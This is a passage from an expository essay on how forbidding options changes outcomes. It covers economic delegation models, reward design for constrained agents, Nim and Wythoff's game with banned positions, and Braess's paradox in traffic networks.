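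In Armstrong and Vickers's model, each project has a payoff u for the agent and v + αu for the designer (the "principal" in economics), where α is the weight the designer gives to the agent's interests. The agent knows which projects are available. The designer knows only how likely different projects are, but can check the payoffs of the one the agent proposes. The best rule permits a project if v is at least some threshold r(u). A naive designer would permit every project that benefits the designer, by setting r(u) = −αu. Armstrong and Vickers prove that if the agent sometimes has more than one project to choose from, the best rule forbids some projects that would benefit the designer, and the gap between its threshold and the naive one widens as u rises.

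The designer can gain by slightly raising the naive rule's threshold for projects that the agent likes. The newly forbidden projects were worth almost nothing to the designer, but forbidding them sometimes leads the agent to choose another permitted project, which is worth clearly more than nothing on average. This effect is larger for projects with a high u, because they can displace more alternatives.

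Their equation for the threshold has a simple solution in some cases. Suppose the designer cares only about v (α = 0), u is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and v is spread evenly between −1 and 1 and independent of u. Suppose also that the number of projects follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model of random counts, with mean μ. Then

r(u) = μu / (4 + μu)

For the project the agent likes most (u = 1), the designer should require a v of at least 0.2 if the agent has one project on average, 0.5 if it has four and 0.75 if it has twelve. Armstrong and Vickers prove under fairly general conditions that the best rule permits a smaller share of projects when the agent has more of them. In the happiness story, the programmers ban only the harm they have seen, even as the AI's options multiply. This result implies that the programmers should also forbid more of the plans they would have welcomed.

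If the agent has to search for projects, the designer may permit some harmful ones to make searching worthwhile for the agent.

### Options along a line

The economist Bengt Holmström began the study of cases where the choice is a quantity, such as a price or a budget, in the 1970s. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) describes the classic problem, in which a principal delegates a decision to an agent who knows more but is biased. The principal can't pay the agent according to the result and can only decide which choices to permit.

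Suppose a hospital lets a ward manager choose how many extra shifts to fund each month. The number needed is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and only the manager knows it. The manager always wants 10 more than the ward needs. The hospital's loss is the square of the difference between the shifts funded and the shifts needed. That loss averages 100 if the manager chooses freely and 833 if the hospital funds 50 shifts every month.

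The best rule is a cap of 90. The manager then funds 10 shifts too many when the ward needs 80 or fewer, and funds 90 when it needs more. This lowers the average loss to about 87. The cap applies when the need is between 80 and 100, and it equals the average need in those months. If the manager wanted 25 extra shifts, the best cap would be 75. When the cap applies, the manager moves to the nearest permitted number, as with the banned speeds, but here the move benefits the hospital.

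A ban in the middle of the range would hurt. If the hospital forbids every number between 40 and 60, a manager who wants 45 picks 40, and one who wants 55 picks 60. These shifts cancel out on average, so they don't reduce the bias, but they make the choices less accurate, which adds 33 to the average loss in the affected months. A gap can help if low needs are much more common than high ones, because it then pushes the manager down more often than up. Ball and Gao show that this can't happen when the bias is constant and the probability density never falls faster than about 2.7-fold over a distance equal to the bias.

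Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, found more general conditions under which the best permitted set is an interval, meaning a range without gaps. They show that these conditions hold when the agent's preferences are close enough to the principal's. Their test, which *Optimal Defaults, Limited Enforcement and the Regulation of Contracts* (2022) restates, uses a quantity called the backward bias:

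T(θ) = F(θ) · (agent's ideal choice at θ − principal's average ideal choice up to θ)

Here θ is the situation that only the agent observes, and F(θ) is the probability that the situation is no higher than θ. If T curves upward throughout, the best permitted set is an interval, a single choice, or no choice at all. If the ward's needs are rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and the bias is a constant b, T equals θ²/2 + bθ, which curves upward.

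The test fails if the manager responds too weakly to the ward's needs. If the manager adds c shifts for each extra one needed, the first term becomes (c − ½)θ², so T curves downward when c is below one half. Suppose a cautious manager funds 30 shifts when the ward needs none and 70 when it needs 100, which makes c equal to 0.4. If the manager has full freedom, the hospital's average loss is 300. If the hospital permits only 25 and 75, the manager picks 25 in the quieter half of months and 75 in the busier half, and the average loss falls to 208. This is the best rule for the hospital, and it bans the whole range from 30 to 70 that the manager used to choose from.

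A gap can also be best when only a few situations are possible. Suppose the ward needs either 0 or 100 extra shifts, and the manager again wants 10 more. Under a cap of 100, the manager funds 10 shifts when none are needed. If the hospital permits only 0 and 100, the manager chooses the right number every time. Anesi and Seidmann (2009), in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, prove that with a limited number of equally likely, evenly spaced situations, a principal who delegates at all must usually ban some middle options to prevent compromises like the 10 shifts. They compare this to telling jurors who are unsure about a murder charge not to convict on a lesser charge unless they agree the defendant committed that offense. As the number of situations grows, the best permitted set approaches Holmström's interval.

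Ball and Gao find another reason for a gap. If the manager has to spend effort to learn what the ward needs, banning the safe middle choice makes guessing less attractive. In practice, regulators often use simple caps. *Persuasion Meets Delegation* (Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk, 2019) shows that a price cap is the best way to regulate a monopolist whose costs are private if demand is linear and the cost distribution has a single peak. *Generalized Delegation* (Amador, Bagwell and Carpizo, 2025) gives conditions under which other sets are best, including short menus. Hospitals use such menus when they ask volunteers to choose from fixed shifts.

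### What the designer needs to know

All these models assume the designer knows a lot about the agent. The hospital must know the size of the manager's bias, whether it varies with need, and how often each level of need occurs. *Random Cap* (2026) looks for rules that still guarantee a payoff when an adversary exploits what the designer does not know, and proposes drawing the cap at random. This result assumes the agent's bias is constant. If the bias varies, a random cap may no longer be best, and the designer may also have to draw a lower limit at random.

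*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) shows that a designer can safely let an agent handle every kind of decision only if their values agree nearly perfectly. If the designer considers only the decisions the agent will actually face, the agent can be judged by its average results, and a capable agent with somewhat different aims can be a better choice than a perfectly aligned one that can do little. A set of bans that works well on one mix of tasks may therefore work poorly on another.

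The person giving the agent instructions may also have reasons to get around a ban. *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (2026) considers people who report their preferences to a software agent that then acts for them. It proves that no guardrail can have all three of these properties:

- It is binding, so an honest report no longer leads to the person's best action.
- It preserves capability, so some report still leads to that action.
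- It is truthful, so nobody gains by misreporting.

If an honest report no longer gets a person their best action but a false report does, the person gains by lying. For example, a travel agent program that books business class only for work trips gives tourists a reason to call their holiday a work trip. This incentive disappears if the program permits the same actions whatever the person reports and picks the best of them for that person. But then a person whose best action isn't permitted can't get it.

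### Changing rewards instead of removing options

Some designers can't remove actions and can only change the agent's rewards. In *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design*, Banihashem, Singla and colleagues (2022) study how such a designer can keep an agent from taking forbidden actions. The agent may follow any policy that scores within a small margin ε of the best, so the designer has to make sure that all of these policies avoid the forbidden actions in every state they visit.

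Large enough penalties will steer the agent to a permitted policy if one exists, but the designer also wants to change the rewards as little as possible. Banihashem and colleagues prove that finding the smallest change is NP-hard, which means that no efficient algorithm can solve every case unless P = NP. Under the same condition, no efficient algorithm can even guarantee a change within a factor of the smallest one that grows almost as fast as the square root of the number of states times the number of actions.

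Making an agent follow one particular policy is easier than keeping it from taking a few actions. An efficient algorithm can find rewards for a single target policy that are close to the cheapest possible. But a list of forbidden actions may leave exponentially many permitted policies, and the designer has to work out which one is cheapest to encourage.

The problem also becomes easy if the agent's actions don't affect which states come next, because the designer can then treat each state separately. Suppose a state offers a forbidden action worth 10 and a permitted one worth 6, and the permitted action has to be worth 1 more than the forbidden one. The smallest change that achieves this lowers the forbidden action to 7.5 and raises the permitted one to 8.5. Its size, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes, is about 3.5, compared with 5 for lowering only the forbidden action.

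For the general problem, Banihashem and colleagues designed a search that starts with the best permitted policy. It then tries forbidding one of that policy's actions, finds the best remaining policy, and keeps it if it better balances performance on the original task against the size of the reward changes needed to teach it. The search thus bans harmless actions to find policies that can be taught with smaller reward changes.

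They tested it on small grids. In one, the designer wanted to keep the agent away from the edge of a cliff, and the search kept the best permitted policy, a longer path to the same goal. In another, the agent earned 10 points for each step on grass that the designer wanted to preserve. The best permitted policy went around the grass to the same goal as before. Teaching that policy scored 9.46 overall, where lower is better. The search found a policy that scored 7.92 and led the agent to a different goal. That policy earned less on the original task, but the designer could make the agent follow it with smaller changes to the rewards.

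## Proofs and computations for games with forbidden positions

The designer and the agent in the delegation models want partly different things, whereas the players of a board game want opposite things, and a ban usually binds both players. Chess and Go are too large to analyze completely, but in some smaller games mathematicians can work out who wins from every position, with and without a ban. Some bans change nothing, while others change the winner in positions of any size.

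### Nim and its solution

Two people play Nim with heaps of tokens. On each turn, a player removes one or more tokens from a single heap. A player who can't move loses, so whoever takes the last token wins. In the three-heap version, {3,2,0} stands for heaps of three, two and zero tokens, in any order.

With perfect play, every position is a win for one of the players. In an N-position, the next player to move can force a win. In a P-position, the previous player can, so the player about to move loses. A backward rule determines which is which:

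- A position is an N-position if at least one move from it leads to a P-position.
- A position is a P-position if no move from it leads to a P-position.

The empty table {0,0,0} is a P-position, because the player to move has no moves. A single heap is an N-position, because the player can take all of it. {1,1,0} is a P-position, because either move leaves a single heap for the opponent. {2,1,0} is an N-position, because taking one token from the larger heap leaves {1,1,0}. Continuing to larger positions in this way classifies every position. The list also gives a winning strategy, which is to move from an N-position to any P-position within reach.

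At the start of the twentieth century, the mathematician Charles Bouton found a formula that replaces this long calculation. When the heap sizes are written in binary, one below the other, the position is a P-position if every column contains an even number of 1s. For example, {1,2,3} becomes 01, 10 and 11, with two 1s in each column, so it is a P-position. The position {1,3,4} becomes 001, 011 and 100, with a single 1 in each of the first two columns, so it is an N-position. The winning move cuts the heap of four to two, which leaves {1,2,3}.

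The formula works because a move changes the digits of only one heap. If every column is even, any move makes at least one column odd. If some columns are odd, the player can choose a heap with a 1 in the leftmost odd column and flip its digits in all the odd columns. This makes the heap smaller, so the move is legal, and it leaves every column even. The nim-sum is the binary number with a 1 in each odd column, so the P-positions are those with a nim-sum of zero.

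### Forbidding one position

In *Cofinite Induced Subgraphs of Impartial Combinatorial Games*, Garrabrant, Friedman and Landsberg (2018) study the effect of forbidding moves to any of a finite set of positions. Their main example forbids only the position {1,1,0}. The results can be worked out by hand using the backward rule.

| Position | In Nim | With {1,1,0} forbidden | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
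| {2,1,0} | N | P | The only winning move led to {1,1,0} |
| {1,1,1} | N | P | Every move led to {1,1,0}, so the player can't move |
| {2,2,0} | P | N | Taking one token now leaves a P-position, {2,1,0} |
| {1,2,3} | P | N | Taking the heap of three now leaves {2,1,0} |
| {1,3,4} | N | P | The only winning move led to {1,2,3} |
| {3,3,0} | P | P | Every move still leaves an N-position |

The ban takes away the only winning move at {2,1,0}, so that position becomes a P-position. Players at {2,2,0} and {1,2,3} can move there, so they gain a winning move. A player at {1,3,4} used to win by moving to {1,2,3}, but that move no longer wins. Each change causes the next, so new P-positions and new N-positions alternate as the heaps get larger.

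At {3,3,0} the ban changes the replies but not the winner. If a player takes two tokens from one heap, the opponent moves to {2,1,0} instead of making the heaps equal at {1,1,0}, and still wins.

When one heap has a single token, the changes continue however large the other heaps get. In Nim, a heap of one forms P-positions with heaps of 2 and 3, 4 and 5, 6 and 7, and so on. After the ban, it forms them with heaps of 3 and 4, 5 and 6, 7 and 8, and so on. Banning a position with two tokens therefore changes the winner at {1,1000,1001}, which has 2,002 tokens.

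Both games have 15 P-positions with no heap larger than seven tokens, but the ban changes eight of them. The seven they share are {0,0,0}, the five equal pairs from {3,3,0} to {7,7,0}, and {2,4,6}.

A ban affects a single optimizer somewhat differently. It never raises the optimizer's best attainable score, and the value-loss bound limits how much that score can fall in states that rarely lead to the banned action. In Nim, by contrast, the ban lets a player at {2,2,0} win, because it takes a winning reply away from the opponent. Nim also has no small losses. The delivery van kept to its northern route when the detour added only half a minute, but a Nim player who loses the last winning move loses the whole game. The effect can therefore pass from position to position without weakening, unless the player has another winning move.

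### What Garrabrant and colleagues prove, and what they observe

In three-heap Nim with any finite set of forbidden positions, every two heap sizes x and y have exactly one third heap size z that makes a P-position. There can't be two, because a player could then move from the larger to the smaller, and no move connects two P-positions. A ban can change z, but Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that z is at most x + y plus the number of forbidden positions.

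Let M be the largest heap in any forbidden position and f the number of forbidden positions. In a P-position whose largest heap z has more than 2M + f tokens, z can't be larger than the other two heaps, x and y, together. Cutting z to each smaller size gives z positions, all of them legal N-positions, so each has a winning move. That move has to reduce x or y, and reducing one of them to a given size can win in only one of these positions. There are only x + y such reductions, so z is at most x + y.

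It follows that, under any finite ban, two-heap Nim returns to its ordinary pattern once the heaps are large enough. Suppose {n,n,0} were an N-position with n greater than 2M + f. A winning move would lead to a P-position {n,m,0} with m smaller than n, but its largest heap would exceed the other two together, which the theorem rules out. So all equal pairs beyond this size are P-positions, as in ordinary Nim. With {1,1,0} forbidden, the theorem guarantees the ordinary pattern from n = 4, and the hand calculation shows that it returns at n = 3.

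Computer plots by Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that three-heap Nim usually does not return to its ordinary pattern of P-positions after some positions are forbidden. The plots cover pairs of heaps below 5,000 tokens. Ordinary Nim produces a highly regular pattern, while forbidding the position {1,1,0} produces a very different one. The data suggest that forbidding any finite set of positions leads to one of these two patterns, usually the second, but Garrabrant and colleagues don't prove this.

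One feature of Nim provably survives every finite ban. Let π(n) be the number of P-positions in which all heaps are smaller than n. As n repeatedly doubles, π(n)/n² approaches a positive constant, so each doubling eventually multiplies the number of P-positions by about four.

For ordinary Nim, they give an exact formula:

π(n) = (3n² − 6ny + 4y² + 3n + 2)/6

where y is the largest power of 2 that is no greater than n. This gives 15 P-positions for n = 8, 51 for n = 16 and 187 for n = 32, and the ratio approaches 1/6. For n = 12, 24, 48 and so on, it approaches about 0.13 instead. The pattern therefore repeats when the scale changes by a factor of two, but not by every factor.

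The proof starts from a balance that no finite ban can upset among large heaps. Take a heap of x tokens and pair it with each of the x smaller heap sizes, including zero. Each pair has one third heap that completes a P-position. If r is the number of P-positions in which x is the middle heap, and b the number in which it is the largest, then

r + 2b + 1 = x

P-positions with x as the largest heap count twice because they contain two smaller heaps, and the 1 stands for {x,x,0}. In Nim, a heap of seven is the largest in {1,6,7}, {2,5,7} and {3,4,7} and never the middle one, so the sum is 0 + 6 + 1 = 7. With {1,1,0} forbidden, a heap of seven is the largest in {3,6,7} and {4,5,7} and the middle one in {1,7,8} and {2,7,9}, so the sum is 2 + 4 + 1 = 7.

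The balance allows different P-positions but restricts their numbers. To show that the ratio converges, Garrabrant and colleagues suppose that it keeps swinging between a higher and a lower value. They then construct a quantity that starts finite, can't fall below zero and drops by a fixed amount with every swing, so the swings must stop. They conjecture that the ratio also converges for more than three heaps and for smaller regions of the pattern.

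### Bans that leave no lasting trace

Forbidding any number of positions doesn't change who wins from any position if all the forbidden ones are N-positions, because a player with a winning move never needs to move to an N-position. This is like banning an option that no optimal plan includes.

Banning a P-position can also change the status of only a few other positions. Garrabrant and colleagues note that forbidding the positions with no moves turns a game into its misère version, in which the player who makes the last move loses. In Nim, this means forbidding the empty table. A player facing {1,0,0} then can't move and loses. As a result, {1,1,0} becomes an N-position and {1,1,1} a P-position, and no further positions change.

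The ban does not change the outcome of any position that has a heap of two or more tokens. If there is exactly one such heap, the player to move can cut it to one token or none, and one of these moves always leaves a P-position. These positions are therefore N-positions both before and after the ban. A game that starts with two or more such heaps must pass through one of these N-positions before it reaches a position whose outcome changed, so its starting position keeps its old outcome.

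Every game of ordinary Nim ends at {0,0,0}, but forbidding that position changes the outcome of only three others. Forbidding {1,1,0}, which many games never reach, changes the outcome of infinitely many positions. How often players reach a position is therefore a poor guide to how many outcomes change when it is forbidden. It matters more whether the positions one move before it have other winning moves.

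### How quickly one change spreads

In *Combinatorial Games with a Pass*, Morrison, Friedman and Landsberg (2018) used a computer to measure how such changes spread. They declared a P-position an automatic win for the player who faces it, instead of forbidding it. No sensible player would move an opponent there, so this affects all other positions exactly as a ban does. They sorted the positions into levels by the size of one heap and calculated each level from the ones below it.

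In one experiment, Morrison and colleagues took a version of Nim they had already altered and changed one more P-position at level 50. The two games diverged quickly, and after about 15 levels nearly half of the P-positions had moved. They liken this to the sensitivity of chaotic systems, in which a tiny disturbance soon makes detailed prediction impossible. Because the starting game was already irregular, the result does not measure how quickly such a change would disrupt ordinary Nim.

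The overall pattern, however, was almost the same in nearly every altered version of Nim. Changing {4,9,13} rather than {3,4,7} made little difference, and neither did the number of positions changed. Even a random change in every column of every level produced a similar pattern. Another ban in this irregular game would therefore invalidate a list of winning moves, but not a description of where P-positions are dense and where they are sparse.

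These figures weight every position at a level equally, although a single game visits only a few of them. For example, a good player who starts at {3,3,5} can take the whole heap of five and win whether or not {1,1,0} is forbidden. Half of all P-positions could therefore move without changing the winner in half of all games. Morrison and colleagues counted positions but did not determine how many of the moved ones good play would reach.

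### A pass in Nim and Chomp

Morrison and colleagues mainly wanted to know what happens when the players share a single pass. Either player can use it before the game reaches its end, and once it is used, neither can pass again. The pass is an extra option, but its effect resembles that of banning many moves. In the ordinary game, a good player hands the opponent a P-position. While the pass is available, the opponent can pass and hand the position back, so moving to a P-position loses.

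They made the comparison exact with a rule for calculating one level of Nim from the last:

W(x+1) = W(x) + M(W(x) + V(x))

W(x) marks the positions at level x from which a player can win by moving to a lower level. V(x) marks the positions that the researchers altered, and the plus sign combines the marks. The procedure M goes through a level and finds its P-positions. For Nim with a pass, the equation is the same, except that V(x) contains all the P-positions that ordinary Nim has at that level. A pass therefore works like infinitely many bans, with some at every level. Morrison and colleagues plotted the result and found the irregular pattern that a single ban usually produces, instead of Nim's regular one.

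A pass affected Chomp differently. In the three-row version of Chomp, players take turns choosing a token and removing it along with every token above it or to its right. The token in the bottom left corner is poisoned, and the player who has to take it loses. *Nonlinear dynamics in combinatorial games* (Friedman and Landsberg, 2007) describes Chomp as one of the simplest games in an unsolved class that includes chess and Go. With a pass, Chomp's pattern kept the same boundary lines and densities of points, but individual points didn't match, so a player who had memorized the winning positions of ordinary Chomp could not rely on them.

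This evidence comes from computer calculations at limited sizes, without proofs. The approach borrows a technique from physics called renormalization, and Friedman and Landsberg acknowledge in *On the geometry of combinatorial games* (2009) that it is not rigorous. A workshop report from BIRS, a mathematics research center in Banff, called their work on it "both controversial and thought provoking". Garrabrant and colleagues later proved one of its predictions, the repetition under doubling.

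### Are solved games more fragile?

Nim, which has a simple solution, changed a great deal when its rules changed, while Chomp, which has no known solution, kept its pattern. Morrison and colleagues therefore suggest that solvable games may be fragile and complex games robust. The idea is that a formula like Bouton's depends on a delicate regularity that most rule changes destroy and that complex games lack to begin with.

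Nim with a pass has proved hard to solve. Bouton's formula relies on treating each heap as a separate game and combining the results. If players could pass even when the table was empty, the pass would be an extra heap with one token. But the rules forbid this, so the extra heap disappears along with the last real one, as *A duality of misère games and play with a pass* (2026) explains. Whether a player can still pass therefore depends on the other heaps, and the game no longer splits into independent parts. The mathematician David Gale offered a prize for a solution to the three-heap game, but the problem was still open in July 2026. *Recursive Patterns in the Chocolate Game* (2026) cites a description of the P-positions only for heaps of up to four tokens.

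Allowing a pass destroyed the game's simple solution, but a small further restriction can restore it. *Multi-Dimensional Chocolate and Nim with a Pass* (2022) considers a rule that forbids passing once every heap has t tokens or fewer. If t is odd, the pass behaves like a fourth heap with one token in all larger positions, and the nim-sum gives the answer. This formula fails if t is even, which includes the usual rule of forbidding a pass only when no tokens remain (t = 0).

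*Restricted Nim with a Pass* (Miyadera and Manabe, 2022) shows that a solved version of Nim remains solved when players may pass. In this version, a player can take at most half of a heap, rounded up. The solution uses Grundy numbers. A position's Grundy number is the smallest whole number, including zero, that is not the Grundy number of any position reachable in one move. P-positions are those with a Grundy number of zero, and the Grundy number for several heaps is the nim-sum of the heaps' Grundy numbers.

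In restricted Nim, an odd heap of t tokens has the Grundy number (t + 1)/2, and an even heap has the same number as a heap of (t − 2)/2. If at least two heaps contain tokens, an available pass changes the position's Grundy number by swapping 0 with 1, 2 with 3, and so on. For example, heaps of three and five have the numbers 2 and 3, whose nim-sum is 1, so they form an N-position without the pass and a P-position with it. The pass changes two heaps of three from a P-position to an N-position.

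This is a counterexample to the claim that solvable games are fragile, and Miyadera and Manabe mention an earlier one. But the pass changes the winner at every P-position except the empty table, because the player to move can always use it at those positions. The game is robust only in that a simple formula describes it both before and after the change. A player who kept using the old list of P-positions would lose against a perfect opponent.

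*A Subtraction Nim with a Pass* (2026) describes a one-heap game in which players may remove only 2, 4n or 4n + 2 tokens for some fixed n. For heaps of at least 12n + 9 tokens, the Grundy numbers while the pass is available can be calculated without the Grundy numbers for the game after it has been used. When n = 1, players may remove 2, 4 or 6 tokens, and this holds from 21 tokens upward.

Two-heap Nim also counts against the suggestion. Its solution is even simpler than three-heap Nim's, yet it recovers from every finite ban, so being solvable is not enough to make a game fragile. In restricted Nim, the pass acts as an extra heap, while in ordinary Nim it makes the heaps depend on each other. Similarly, in the theory of the second best, the old settings remain optimal if the problem splits into parts that don't affect each other. The other half of the suggestion, that complex games are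 robust, rests largely on the plots of Chomp.

### Wythoff's game and the moves it can spare

Wythoff's game uses two heaps. A player may take any number of tokens from one heap, as in Nim, or the same number from both, and whoever takes the last token wins. The first P-positions after the empty table are (1,2), (3,5), (4,7), (6,10) and (8,13). The nth is

(⌊φn⌋, ⌊φ²n⌋)

where φ is the golden ratio, about 1.618, and the brackets mean rounding down. Every positive whole number appears in exactly one pair, and the heaps in the nth pair differ by n.

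Mathematicians call a move redundant if removing it from the rules leaves all P-positions the same. *Extensions and restrictions of Wythoff's game preserving its P positions* (Duchêne, Fraenkel and colleagues, 2010) proved that Wythoff's game has no redundant moves. Each move is the only winning move from some position. At (1,5), for example, the only winning move is to take three tokens from the larger heap, which leaves (1,2). If the rules forbade taking exactly three tokens from a heap, a player at (1,5) could not reach any of the original P-positions, so the set of P-positions would change.

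Yet a ban that looks much broader changes none of the P-positions. *Two Variants of Wythoff's Game Preserving Its P-positions* (Ho, 2012) forbids moves that take tokens from the smaller heap alone, which removes moves from infinitely many positions. This doesn't contradict the theorem by Duchêne and colleagues, which concerns bans on a move wherever it occurs. Under Ho's rule, players can still take three tokens from a heap as long as it isn't the smaller one.

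The proof shows that a player never needs the forbidden moves. Suppose the heaps have a and b tokens, with a smaller than b, and don't form a P-position. Exactly one heap size, the partner of a, forms a P-position with a. If the partner is smaller than b, the player reduces the larger heap to that size. If it is larger than b, the player takes the same number of tokens from both heaps to reach the P-position whose heaps also differ by b − a. At (4,6), for example, the partner of 4 is 7, so the player takes one token from each heap and leaves (3,5).

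The ban can still change which move a player makes. At (5,7), a player could win in the original game by taking one token from the smaller heap, leaving (4,7). Ho's rule forbids that move, but the player can still win by taking two tokens from each heap, leaving (3,5), or four from the larger heap, leaving (5,3). Every position keeps the same outcome, so this is a local change. Ho also proves that forbidding any further type of move, such as taking three tokens from the larger heap, would change the P-positions.

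### Regular shifts in Wythoff's game

Even when a ban changes every P-position, the new P-positions may be easy to find from the old ones. In *Variants of Wythoff game with terminal positions or blocking maneuvers*, Renard and Rigo (2025) end the game as soon as the heaps contain at most ℓ tokens in total, and the player who gets there wins. This amounts to forbidding every move out of these small positions, so they all become P-positions.

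For ℓ = 1, every P-position of Wythoff's game except the empty table loses one token from each heap, so (3,5) becomes (2,4) and (4,7) becomes (3,6). Apart from the empty table, no P-position of the old game is still one in the new game. A player could adapt to this by learning one short rule, even though the effect is more drastic, measured by the number of changed positions, than that of the ban on {1,1,0} in Nim, which left some positions unchanged.

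For larger ℓ, the shifts vary from position to position but remain bounded. Renard and Rigo prove that the first P-position outside the final set is (ℓ + 1, 2ℓ + 2). In each later one, the smaller heap is the smallest number above ℓ that no earlier pair has used, and the difference between the heaps is one more than in the previous pair. For ℓ = 2, this gives (3,6), (4,8), (5,10) and (7,13). If we number these pairs from n = 0, the smaller heap stays within about 1.62ℓ tokens of φn + ℓ + 1 for every n. On a graph, the P-positions therefore stay close to a line with the same slope as before.

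A ban can have a larger effect when the opponent chooses it anew on every turn. In a variant that Renard and Rigo also analyze, a player who has just moved may forbid up to two of the opponent's possible replies, for that turn only. The backward rule changes so that a position is an N-position only if at least three moves lead to P-positions, since the opponent can block two. Apart from the empty table, the P-positions are all the pairs (n, 2n + 1) and (n, 2n + 2).

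Letting the opponent block two moves changes the slope of the P-positions from about 1.62 to 2, so their distance from the old ones grows without limit. For example, 100 forms a P-position with 162 in Wythoff's game and with 163 when the game ends at one token, but with 201 and 202 when the opponent can block two moves. If the opponent can block only one move, some P-positions follow the new slope and others keep the old one. The new positions are regular in both cases, but a player can't find them by searching near the old ones.

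## Proofs about closing a link in a shared network

On a shared road network, a ban can help or hurt everyone at once, unlike in the board games, where any ban that helped one player hurt the other. Each driver picks the quickest route, but the time it takes to drive a road depends on how many other drivers pick it.

### What drivers settle on

At user equilibrium, no driver can save time by switching routes, so all the routes in use between two places take the same time and no unused route is quicker. John Wardrop formulated this condition in 1952. The standard model assumes that no single driver noticeably affects the traffic.

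A single controller assigning routes would often choose differently from drivers who each pick their own. *Selfish Routing and the Price of Anarchy* (Roughgarden, 2007) illustrates this with two roads between the same places. The first always takes 60 minutes. The second takes 60 minutes if everyone uses it and proportionally less if fewer do. At equilibrium everyone takes the second road, because it is never slower than the first. A controller would send half the drivers each way, so half would take 60 minutes and half 30, for an average of 45. But this isn't an equilibrium, since anyone on the first road could save almost half an hour by switching.

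The average travel time at equilibrium here is 4/3 of the average under the controller. Roughgarden shows that this ratio, called the price of anarchy, is at most 4/3 in any network where the travel time on each road rises linearly with traffic.

Closing a road doesn't help these drivers, because the trip takes 60 minutes whichever road stays open. A closure can help only if the equilibrium is worse than the controller's plan, and even then it may not.

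### A closure that helps every driver

In 1968 the mathematician Dietrich Braess described a network in which closing a link helps. *Selfish routing* (Nowé, 2012) uses a version with 4,000 drivers who travel from A to B every morning, through either C or D. The roads from A to C and from D to B slow down with traffic, each taking N/100 minutes when N drivers use it. The roads from A to D and from C to B each always take 45 minutes.

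Without a link between C and D, 2,000 drivers take each route, and each trip lasts 20 + 45 = 65 minutes. A driver who switched would be the 2,001st on the other congested road and would need 65.01 minutes, so nobody switches. If 3,000 drivers went through C and 1,000 through D, the trips would take 75 and 55 minutes, and drivers would move to the route through D until the times were equal.

Now suppose the city opens a link from C to D that takes no time. The first driver to go from A to C to D to B needs only about 40 minutes, so others follow. The road from A to C takes at most 40 minutes, even with all 4,000 drivers on it, so reaching D through C is always quicker than taking the 45-minute road from A. For the same reason, a driver at C always gets to B faster through D. Everyone ends up on the new route, which takes 40 + 0 + 40 = 80 minutes. A driver who returned to either old route would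 need 40 + 45 = 85 minutes, so nobody switches back.

Closing the link cuts every trip from 80 minutes to 65. Half the drivers still go to C first and change only their route from there. The other half go from A to D instead, so they change course before they would have reached the closed link.

### Whose measure improves

If a controller assigned the routes, the same closure would make the average trip slightly longer. With the link open, the best plan sends 500 drivers over it, at 45 minutes each, and splits the other 3,500 between the old routes, at 67.5 minutes each. The average is 64.7 minutes, compared with 65 when the link is closed. The closure adds about 19 seconds to the average trip under a controller, but it saves drivers who choose for themselves 15 minutes. This happens because removing part of a network can't improve the best possible outcome but can bring the equilibrium closer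 to it, as Motter and Timme (2018) explain in *Antagonistic Phenomena in Network Dynamics*.

The proof that a single optimizer can't gain from losing an option applies to the traffic as a whole too, but for a measure that no driver cares about. As Roughgarden recounts, Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten proved in 1956 that equilibrium traffic minimizes the quantity

Φ = Σₑ ∫₀^fₑ cₑ(x) dx

where fₑ is the traffic on road e and cₑ(x) is the time that road takes with x drivers. To calculate Φ, imagine the drivers joining each road one at a time, and add up the time each would need given only those already there. This leaves out the delay that each driver causes for the earlier ones.

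In the example, closing the link raises Φ, which the traffic minimizes, from 160,000 to 220,000 driver-minutes. Total travel time, which the city cares about, falls from 320,000 to 260,000. The same can happen when an agent's objective differs from its designer's.

Braess's paradox is therefore evidence about groups of agents that each choose for themselves, or about outcomes that no participant is optimizing. The website *The Braess Paradox* likewise limits the paradox's relevance to networks whose users make decentralized decisions, such as the internet.

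A single system can show a similar effect if it doesn't settle at its own optimum. Motter and Timme describe cells that grow more slowly after losing one gene, then recover some of that growth after losing another. In their model, the cell stays as close as possible to its old state after the first loss, even if it would have to change more widely to grow faster. The second loss pushes it toward that wider change.

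### How demand changes the result

The same closure can help, hurt or do nothing, depending on the number of drivers.

| Drivers | Trip with link open (minutes) | Trip with link closed (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 40 | 55 |
| 3,000 | 60 | 60 |
| 4,000 | 80 | 65 |
| 4,500 | 90 | 67.5 |
| 6,000 | 90 | 75 |
| 9,000 | 90 | 90 |
| 10,000 | 95 | 95 |

With few drivers, the link is a useful shortcut. Above 4,500 drivers, the congested roads would take longer than 45 minutes if everyone used them, so some drivers return to the fixed-time roads. At 9,000 or more, nobody uses the link, and closing it makes no difference. A city that tested the closure on a quiet holiday could therefore misjudge its effect on working days.

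Pas and Principio derived the range of demand in 1997 for symmetrical networks of this kind. Zverovich and Avineri (2012), in *Braess' Paradox in a Generalised Traffic Network*, state their result and extend it to roads with any linear travel times. In the symmetrical case, the paradox occurs if and only if the number of drivers Q satisfies

2a / (3b₁ + b₂) < Q < 2a / (b₁ − b₂)

Here a is how many minutes longer each slow road takes than the link when both are empty. Each extra driver adds b₁ minutes on the easily congested roads and b₂ on the slow roads and the link. In the example, a is 45, b₁ is 0.01 and b₂ is 0, so the range runs from 3,000 to 9,000 drivers.

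The positions of the roads also matter. If both congested roads started at A and both 45-minute roads ended at B, the rest of the trip would take 45 minutes from either C or D. Zverovich and Avineri show that nobody would use the link in such a network, however many drivers there were.

With 4,500 drivers, the trip takes 4/3 as long with the link open as with it closed. Roughgarden shows that this is the largest possible ratio if travel times rise linearly and all drivers share an origin and a destination. If times can rise more steeply, closing k links can divide the travel time by at most k + 1, so closing one link can at most halve it. Links that touch the origin or the destination don't count toward k, so closing only such links never shortens the trip.

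These limits no longer hold if two groups of drivers have different origins and destinations. In one family of networks, adding a single link raises the two groups' travel times from 0 and 1 to two consecutive Fibonacci numbers, which grow exponentially with the size of the network.

### How common the paradox is in theory

Some layouts rule out the paradox whatever the travel times. A network is series-parallel if it can be built by repeatedly joining roads end to end or side by side. In a two-way network where every road lies on some route, the paradox can occur for some travel times and demand if and only if the network is not series-parallel (Milchtaich, 2006). Braess's network, with its link between two parallel routes, is the simplest network that is not series-parallel.

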